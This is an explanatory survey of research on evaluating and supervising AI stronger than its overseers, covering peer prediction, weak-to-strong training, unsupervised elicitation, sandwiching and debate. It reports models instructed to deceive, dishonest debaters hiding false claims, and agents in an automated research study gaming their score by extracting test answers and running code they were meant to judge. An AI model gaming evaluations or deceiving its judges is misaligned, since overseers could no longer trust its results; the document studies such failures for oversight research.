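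A high correlation is also easy to get when the models differ widely in ability. GPT-4o-mini is so much weaker than GPT-5.5 that almost any sensible test will put them in the right order. Testers most need a new method for the best models, but the correlation can be high even if a test ranks those wrongly. A test that reversed the order of the best three of 11 models and ranked the rest correctly would still have a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true order, which is higher than SepaRank's 0.94.

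A disagreement about the top models would also be hard to interpret. If a new test ranked two leading models differently from the old benchmarks, the benchmarks might have run out of hard questions or contain errors that only the better model avoids, or the new test might be wrong. The benchmarks could not show which explanation is right, which is why a new test is needed.

A stricter trial would use a subject where superhuman performance can already be measured in other ways. A tester could, for example, have chess programs write and answer questions about positions without seeing any game results, then compare the resulting ranking with the programs' ratings. If the method correctly ranked programs rated 3,000, 3,200 and 3,400, it would have worked at least once above the human level. The result might not carry over to medicine, but it would be stronger evidence than agreement with examination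 questions.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

People may also know something useful about a question they can't answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a machine's accuracy from such judgements alone.

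Each question has K options, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. The tester picks an option at random and asks its specialist whether that option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the tester has an ordinary answer key for that question. If the specialist says no, the tester knows one wrong option and records whether the machine chose it.

With four options, suppose the machine chooses the ruled-out option 5 per cent of the time. Whenever the machine is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out that particular one in a third of cases. The 5 per cent therefore represents a third of its errors, so it is wrong 15 per cent of the time and right 85 per cent. The general formula gives the same result. If q is the share of questions on which the machine avoids the ruled-out option, then

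accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which for K = 4 and q = 0.95 is 2.85 − 2, or 0.85.

This works only if the tester chooses the option at random. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong option, which a good machine would also avoid. Suppose a machine is wrong 15 per cent of the time, always by choosing the most plausible wrong option, and specialists rule that option out in a tenth of cases instead of a third. The machine would then choose a ruled-out option 1.5 per cent of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 95.5 per cent instead of the true 85 per cent.

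The specialists' mistakes distort the score more than mistakes in an ordinary answer key would. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer on 2 per cent of four-option questions, a perfect machine will choose the ruled-out option on those questions, and the formula will put its accuracy at 94 per cent. An ordinary key with the same error rate would put it at 98 per cent. The distortion grows with the number of options, because the formula multiplies the specialists' error rate by K − 1.

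A judgement that rules out one option also carries less information than one that identifies the correct answer, so the tester needs more judgements. According to Yin and colleagues, the same precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the machine's accuracy. For four options and an accuracy of 85 per cent, that is about 3.4 times as many. In one of their experiments, a model assigned Japanese financial reports to 16 industries and was right about 20 per cent of the time, for which the formula gives about 71 times as many.

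On four benchmarks of general knowledge, medicine, science and mathematics, the estimates mostly came within two to four percentage points of the accuracy calculated from the full answer keys. On medical licensing questions, the estimate was 90.6 per cent, compared with 92.7. Combining ruled-out options with a small number of ordinary answers reduced the random variation. Yin and colleagues generated the judgements from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but does not show how often real specialists would be wrong or decline to judge.

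Somebody must also write a list of options that includes the correct answer. This is easy when the options are hospital departments. For an unsolved research problem, the correct answer may be one that nobody has thought of, so a machine that found it could not select it from the list. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended tasks into multiple choice, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a fault comes from their part.

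### Answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction, a method from economics, needs no judgement about whether an answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant is to have given its answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. Qiu and colleagues call this weaker model the expert, though it does not have to know the subject. The second participant's score is the improvement:

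score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

If reading the second answer raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Each participant takes each role in turn, and the scores add up. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help an outsider predict what others will say, including their likely mistakes, while someone who knows less can't help predict what a more knowledgeable person will say. The expert is also scored with a logarithmic rule, which rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does.

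Qiu and colleagues restate a proof that honesty is stable under these rules if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related. In that case, a model can't expect to gain by lying when all the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives any model a higher expected score. They add a proof that honesty is almost as stable when beliefs differ, if the differences are bounded and there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population.

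"Honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, even if the belief is false. If most participants sincerely believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, answering "Sydney" would probably help the expert predict the others' answers, while answering "Canberra" might not. The proofs also cover only cases where a single model lies. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

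Surprisingly, a weak expert can be an advantage in peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to deceive and others to answer honestly, then compared peer prediction with asking the smaller expert model to judge the answers directly. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers' explanation is that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than it would harm a stronger expert's.

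The pattern is not entirely regular. When the participants were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, a 1.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 77 per cent of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on only 44 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Deliberate lies are also easier to detect than ordinary mistakes. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared scores with whether participants' answers were correct. The participants were models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

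| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction with correctness | Correlation of direct judging with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these figures are low, partly because a continuous score can't correlate very strongly with marks that are only right or wrong. Averages for whole subjects are more informative. With these averages, peer prediction scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy in both mathematics and biology. The correlation was almost zero (0.02) in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with better scores tended to be less accurate.

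The tester therefore has to know in advance which expert to use and for which subjects. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is practical, but it again requires an answer key, and it assumes that an expert that works on questions people can answer will also work on those they can't.

### What people still have to supply

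| Test | What people still have to do | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Write the rules and confirm that the questions are related as claimed | The tester found few contradictions |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | Settle the alleged errors on which the models disagree | Rivals could not prove many errors |
| SepaRank | Set the rules and find independent evidence that the ranking means something | The model predicts its rivals' commitments and divides their opinions |
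| Ruling out options | List the possible answers and reject wrong ones reliably | The model is usually right on multiple-choice questions |
| Peer prediction | Choose an expert model, using questions with known answers | The model's answers help to predict those of others |

As machines improve, these jobs do not all become harder at the same rate. Rotating a chessboard takes no more skill when the program is stronger, so consistency checks will remain usable, although large contradictions may become very hard to find. People can settle an alleged error only as long as the errors are simple enough to explain to them. Specialists can keep ruling out options in their own fields, but a machine may eventually be right about the heart more often than the heart specialist. The machine would then lose marks for a correct diagnosis that the specialist had rejected, as it would with an ordinary answer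 key.

Only the method of ruling out options estimates the share of a machine's answers that are correct. Consistency checks can prove that a machine made a mistake, and the other three tests compare it with whichever machines take part. Testers would have to let people enter too to find out whether a machine had passed the human level, which SepaRank's format would allow. Strong human solvers would show how the machines compare with people at predicting one another's commitments, but their scores would still depend on whether those commitments were true.

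## Experiments in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model

The peer prediction experiments used a weak model to score much stronger ones. In the experiments described here, a weak model trains a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, and researchers measure whether it then performs better than the weak model. If it does, people might be able to train a machine to correctly answer questions that they often get wrong themselves.

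### A small model in place of people

Nobody can yet test this properly with human teachers and a machine that is far better than they are, because they could not say afterwards whether its answers were right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used an analogy instead. A small language model stood in for people and a large one for the superhuman machine, on tasks for which the researchers already had the correct answers. Their procedure, which they developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

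1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, which means training it further on examples of one particular task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh set of questions and gets some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's answers. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for the best the large model can do at the task.

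All three models take the same test. If the student scores higher than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure its extent by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 74 and the ceiling model 80, the student has gained 14 of the 20 available points, or 70 per cent of the gap. This percentage is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

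The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as recognising sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
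| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences: about 10 to 20 points more |

The poor result on the last task is the most worrying, because RLHF relies on such predictions. The results also show no single trend to extrapolate, since with a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess. None of the improvements worked on every task.

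The research group EleutherAI also found the basic effect in models not made by OpenAI. It appeared consistently on 21 language datasets when a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. Most of the group's attempts to increase the effect failed, though rewarding confidence may have helped.

The percentage of the gap recovered becomes erratic when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a student beat its supervisor by 2.2 points and recovered about 2,700 per cent of the gap, because the ceiling model had scored less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor.

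### No ceiling without correct answers

The third step requires correct answers for training, and all three scores require them for marking. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have correct answers for tasks that only a superhuman machine can do. The performance gap recovered therefore cannot be calculated in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

Without knowing the correct answers, a tester cannot tell whether the student is better than its supervisor. Suppose the two disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, so that exactly one of them is right on each of the 20. The tester sees the same answers whether the student is right on 17 of them, which puts it 14 percentage points ahead, or on three, which puts it 14 points behind.

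Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, without some correct answers, no procedure can determine whether training helped, however many unmarked questions it uses. They construct two possible worlds in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical, and only the truth differs. In the first, one supervisor has a mean squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so training made things worse. In the second, their errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training helped.

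Someone still has to be able to supply correct answers, but the number needed may be small. In the example with 100 questions, correct answers to the 20 disputed ones would settle which model is better. Li and Cai likewise find that the number required depends mainly on how much the other data leave undetermined, which can be very little.

A high recovered gap shows that a student can be more accurate than its supervisor. It does not show that the student is superhuman, because the formula compares the student with another copy of the same model, not with people. If that copy scores 80 per cent and human experts score 90, a student that recovers the whole gap is still worse than the experts.

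The method also cannot certify a machine's answers to questions that people cannot settle. A developer might find that a training method recovers 80 per cent of the gap on many tasks with known answers, then use it on one whose answers are unknown. Trusting the result means assuming that the new task resembles the old ones in whatever made the method work. That assumption is easier to defend if researchers understand why students outperform their teachers.

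### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large pretrained model has already learned a great deal about most tasks that people set it. If the task is to identify favourable film reviews, the supervisor only needs to indicate this, not teach the model what a favourable review is. Labels can indicate the task even if many of them are wrong.

The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters more than the number. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review in five. If the mistakes follow no pattern that the student can detect, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to label each review by whether the reviewer liked the film. The student may learn this rule and get nearly every review right. But if all the mistakes come from taking sarcastic reviews literally, the student can fit every label by doing the same. It will then also get one review in five wrong.

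Li and Cai work out exactly which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits, for a simple class of students that can represent only certain patterns. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one for the student.

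Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes and avoided others. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The students in the experiments often agreed more than that, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although the researchers had trained all of them to match the supervisor's answers. Large models seem to have difficulty learning a small model's errors from a limited number of examples.

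This also explains why rewarding confidence can help. The extra reward reduces the student's penalty for contradicting a label when its own knowledge strongly supports a different answer. On the language tasks, the reward reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. It can do harm if the student is confidently mistaken, and it did not help when the two models were close in size.

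### A gain followed by a plateau

A student trained on unlimited answers from its supervisor would eventually learn to reproduce them perfectly, including the errors. It would then recover none of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student learning the task before it learns its supervisor's errors.

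In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse weak-to-strong generalization in a simplified mathematical model. The model represents the truth as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and training turns the student towards it in small steps. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the truth. On the difficult tasks they consider, noise then overwhelms the training signal, and the student fails to learn even from correct labels.

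Pretraining provides a better start. If it brings the student close enough to the right direction, each step tends to pull it closer still, even when the labels come from a flawed supervisor. Apart from a remainder that becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows, Yao and colleagues prove that

expected error after T steps ≤ w × starting error + (1 − w) × plateau

where the error is the squared distance from the truth, the starting error is the largest that this good start allows, and the weight w shrinks towards 0 as training continues. With a starting error of 1 and a plateau of 0.2, the limit is 0.6 when w is one half and 0.28 when w is one tenth. More training cannot bring it below 0.2.

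The plateau has two parts. One comes from the randomness of individual training steps, and smaller steps reduce it. The other is proportional to the square of the supervisor's bias, so doubling the bias quadruples it. The result is an upper limit on the student's error, so the student is certain to beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's error is above that limit.

The proof guarantees success only for students that start within a few degrees of the truth, but in simulations, students that started within about 45 degrees quickly overtook their supervisor and then levelled off. A student that started about 84 degrees away never overtook its supervisor. When training went on much longer, the successful students slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level.

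Yao and colleagues then tested versions of real language models saved at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters. Each student was trained to predict which chatbot answers people find more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions improved steadily and then fluctuated around a roughly constant level.

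The same researchers checked how easily a simple linear formula could read the relevant concept from each version's internal activations. This measure predicted the student's performance better than pretraining loss did. The experiments cover only two model families and one kind of task. The mathematical model replaces pretraining with a much simpler statistical procedure, so it matches the shape of the experimental results rather than their numerical values.

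Burns and colleagues had already seen students get worse when trained for too long. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But they could find that moment only by checking the student against the correct answers, so they did not count stopping there as a legitimate method.

### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

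Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and the problem it represents. The first is that a small model's errors hardly appear in the text used to train a large model, so the large model has to learn them from scratch. Human errors are common in that text, and pretraining teaches the model to predict them. A superhuman model trained on human labels could therefore easily learn to give the answer a person would, even when it could give a more accurate one. The experiments may have succeeded partly because the large models had seen so few of the small models' mistakes in pretraining.

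The second difference is that the large model may already have seen people do the tasks well. Correct answers to simple science questions, for example, appear on many web pages. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels, even if the model has acquired it.

To test this second concern, Burns and colleagues took image models that had learned from pictures without any labels and trained them on labels from a weaker supervisor, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. The student became considerably better than AlexNet at naming what was in a picture, although the only labels it had seen were AlexNet's. This is encouraging, but people had invented the categories and could recognise them.

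Both differences probably make the published results look better than what human supervisors would get with a superhuman student. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having children about eight years old label examples for the strongest available models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults could still grade the results.

### Removing the supervisor

If the student already has the knowledge and the supervisor mostly adds mistakes, it may be better to do without the supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training examples. Their method searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others.

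For example, the model might have to label four claims as true or false. The first pair says that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The second pair makes the same two comparisons between writing correct code and cheating on the code's tests. To be consistent, the labels must make exactly one claim in each pair true. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless meets this requirement, but so does labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. The model chooses the first labeling because it fits a concept of harmlessness learned in pretraining.

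A computer cannot try every combination of labels for thousands of examples, so the method builds up a good set gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and checks whether the whole set has improved. It can revise earlier labels, and at first it sometimes accepts a change for the worse, to avoid settling too early on a poor set. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished set.

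*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates such methods to compression. It defines the most coherent labels as those that a compressor using the pretrained model's predictions could store in the fewest bits. This definition requires more than an absence of contradictions, but which labels count as most coherent then depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

The model scored 90.9 per cent on a test of common misconceptions when trained on its own labels, compared with 92.0 per cent when trained on correct ones. Its accuracy in checking solutions to school mathematics problems was 77.0 per cent with its own labels and 78.1 per cent with correct ones. People can do both tasks, so neither tests superhuman ability.

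In another task, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to decide which was the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the answer key did not depend on human guesses. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time. The model reached about 80 per cent after training on its own labels, and did no better after training on the correct ones. It scored well below 80 per cent when given the human labels as examples.

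This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can exceed people at a task without learning from correct answers, and that a tester can confirm it. The human score comes from only 100 test examples, so it could be off by about ten points either way, but an error of that size would not close the gap. However, the model was compared with only five annotators, and a specialist in identifying authors might do better. The task also had an answer key, which the researchers withheld from the model and then used to mark the result.

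The method cannot bring out a concept that the model does not already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and its labels matched the hidden preference no more often than random guesses would.

They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with rewards from a model that had labelled its own examples. This assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another model gave these scores, so they do not show which assistant people would have judged better.

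### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

A model may base its labels on something other than the truth, and a tester without an answer key might never notice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to provoke this. They tested several methods that use no labels, including one related to Wen's that takes less compute, and others that train on easy questions in the hope that the model will then answer hard ones correctly.

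In one dataset, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another, the task was to say whether politicians' statements were true, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

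Unbalanced training examples were also a problem. A company that wants to detect malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless ones to train on. When at least 99 per cent of the examples were harmless, no method that learned from them could rank a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training instead on easy labelled questions from another subject reached 87 per cent with a large model but only 67 per cent with a small one.

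Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics questions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods gave confident verdicts on both. Combining several methods sometimes helped but solved none of the three problems reliably. The researchers knew about all these failures only because they had kept the correct labels. They did not test weak-to-strong training, but it could also lead a student to learn a prominent feature that happens to fit its supervisor's labels.

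### Larger gains in 2026

By 2026, researchers had several ways to recover more of the gap. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes one in which the weak model criticises the student's answers instead of labelling them. A gain on one dataset may still disappear on another. Le and colleagues trained students to predict human preferences on one dataset, then tested them on others that also concerned helpfulness or harmlessness. One student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.6 on another.

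Penalising the student whenever its internal representations moved far from those it had after pretraining gave better results. In the same case, the student's lead over its supervisor grew to 2.3 points on the original dataset and 4.4 on the other. The method did not always work, and one student remained 2.6 points behind its supervisor on a new dataset. Students trained without the penalty scored on average 6.4 points below the ceiling on new datasets, but only 1.2 points of this came from the weak supervision. Students trained on correct labels also lost the other 5.2 points.

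The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

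One of their methods, which recovered 78 per cent, treats each weak label as a piece of evidence. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 70 per cent of the time on examples like this one, but the strong model gives A only a 20 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

so the student learns from a label that leans towards B. The method then uses the trained student's own predictions to correct the labels again.

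The 97 per cent figure is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and were told the performance gap recovered each time, so they could keep methods that happened to score well on that test set. Some also extracted correct answers from the scores. If a test has 1,000 questions and the gap is 20 points, changing one answer from wrong to right raises the recovered gap by 0.5 percentage points, which reveals the correct answer to that question. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and on a mathematics task, one chose the most common answer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

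Trials on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, which was still twice the human result. The other recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor at coding. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer in coding.

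When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it added half a point, which was within the margin of error. They suspect their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported better results on a different problem. Agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models, and their best method still worked in a separate behavioural test and on a model 4.5 times larger. The researchers defined success as closing the gap to a perfect safety score, so they did not need a ceiling model, but they did need a benchmark that scored safe behaviour correctly.

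## Experiments in which a weak judge is helped to assess a stronger model

The weak supervisors in those experiments worked alone, and the student had to make up for their mistakes. Scalable oversight aims to prevent such mistakes by giving a weaker judge enough help to assess a stronger system correctly. The help usually comes from an AI system at least as capable as the one being assessed, so the judge also has to decide when to trust that help.

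### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising on models with more knowledge than some people but less than others. GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated those strangers. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get good advice from it without asking a doctor.

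This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure. Non-experts work with the model, using the oversight method being tested, until they are satisfied with its answers. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written. Experts then check the answers, and the researchers improve the method and try again.

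The experts must know the right answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a method works or only makes the non-experts confident. They must also give the non-experts no help before the final check, because nobody could give such help with a machine that outperforms every expert. The aim is a method dependable enough that people can eventually use it without that check. But each experiment tests the method only on a machine that experts can still correct.

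Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which stored answer keys replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. On both tasks, people with the model's help scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

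Ten people took part, five on each task, and the results leave out one from each group. These two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, better than the model's best result. Excluding them fits the design, since they didn't count as non-experts, but it leaves only eight people. The experiment shows that people can get more out of an unreliable model than it gives them by default, but not how they would fare with a model that was trying to mislead them.

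### Debate with perfect players

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge instead receives one written proof, it can decide the problems in NP, those for which a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

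Chess shows why a second debater helps. Suppose a judge must decide whether White can force a win within 40 moves from a certain position. A written proof would have to cover every reply Black could make at every move, which is far too much to read. In a debate, one system plays White and the other plays Black. If both play perfectly, White wins within 40 moves exactly when such a win can be forced, and the judge only has to recognise a checkmate.

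Debaters can narrow down other disputes in a similar way. If one step in a calculation of about a million steps is wrong, a critic can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has a single step to check. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a dispute about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library is installed. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the program. Critique-resilient benchmarking relies on the same idea, since people rule only on specific alleged errors.

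### Errors that nobody can locate

The critic in the million-step example has to know where the error is. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the faulty one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had arisen in practice by 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims must be false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and this is infeasible if the number is large enough. If it guesses, it will probably challenge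 a true claim and lose.

Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest debater has to do. The prover still breaks its argument into smaller claims, but the estimator only has to give each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it has the direction right, it earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error. In the example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90 per cent. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it cannot expect to gain by picking any of them.

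Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can defend itself like this against any dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. The number of claims per round must stay small, because each extra claim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computing power by about eight. The proof also assumes that the judge correctly answers the small question left at the end.

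The estimator's new power makes it harder to defend some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the individual claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The requirement is

chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim fails

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has at most a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8 per cent chance of failing. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail.

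The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so a defeat for the prover does not show that its answer was wrong. Even a stable argument may earn little reward. The honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which it breaks the problem down. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, when the last round is worth up to 1. A reward this small might be hard to detect in noisy training. The theory is also recent, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

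### Evidence that the judge cannot see

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments in 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. This setup favours debate, because in half the consultancy cases the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer, with no opponent to contradict it.

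The results also depend on what the judge can read. In 2024 Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a story that the judge could not see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. In another 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave the judge the same material as the debaters in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these subjects and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

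Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that when a story is hidden from the judge, some of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge check an argument. A quotation from the right page may settle a question about a story. That would be useful with a machine that has read a million documents. But the mathematician with an unreadable proof already has every page, so experiments in which the judge can see everything are closer to her problem.

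### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested that case with 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a logic benchmark. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, accepted or rejected it. Each argued for its own position over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong, which made the comparison fairer than the earlier ones.

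The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can reward a judge that gives the same verdict every time. They first calculated a separate score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For each verdict, a hit means the judge gave it rightly, a false alarm means the judge gave it wrongly, and a miss means the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is right 80 times, but it scores 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Another judge accepts 70 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. It is also right 80 times, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

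The table's last column shows how often the judges worked through the problem themselves, in a sample of cases where their verdict was right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
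| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

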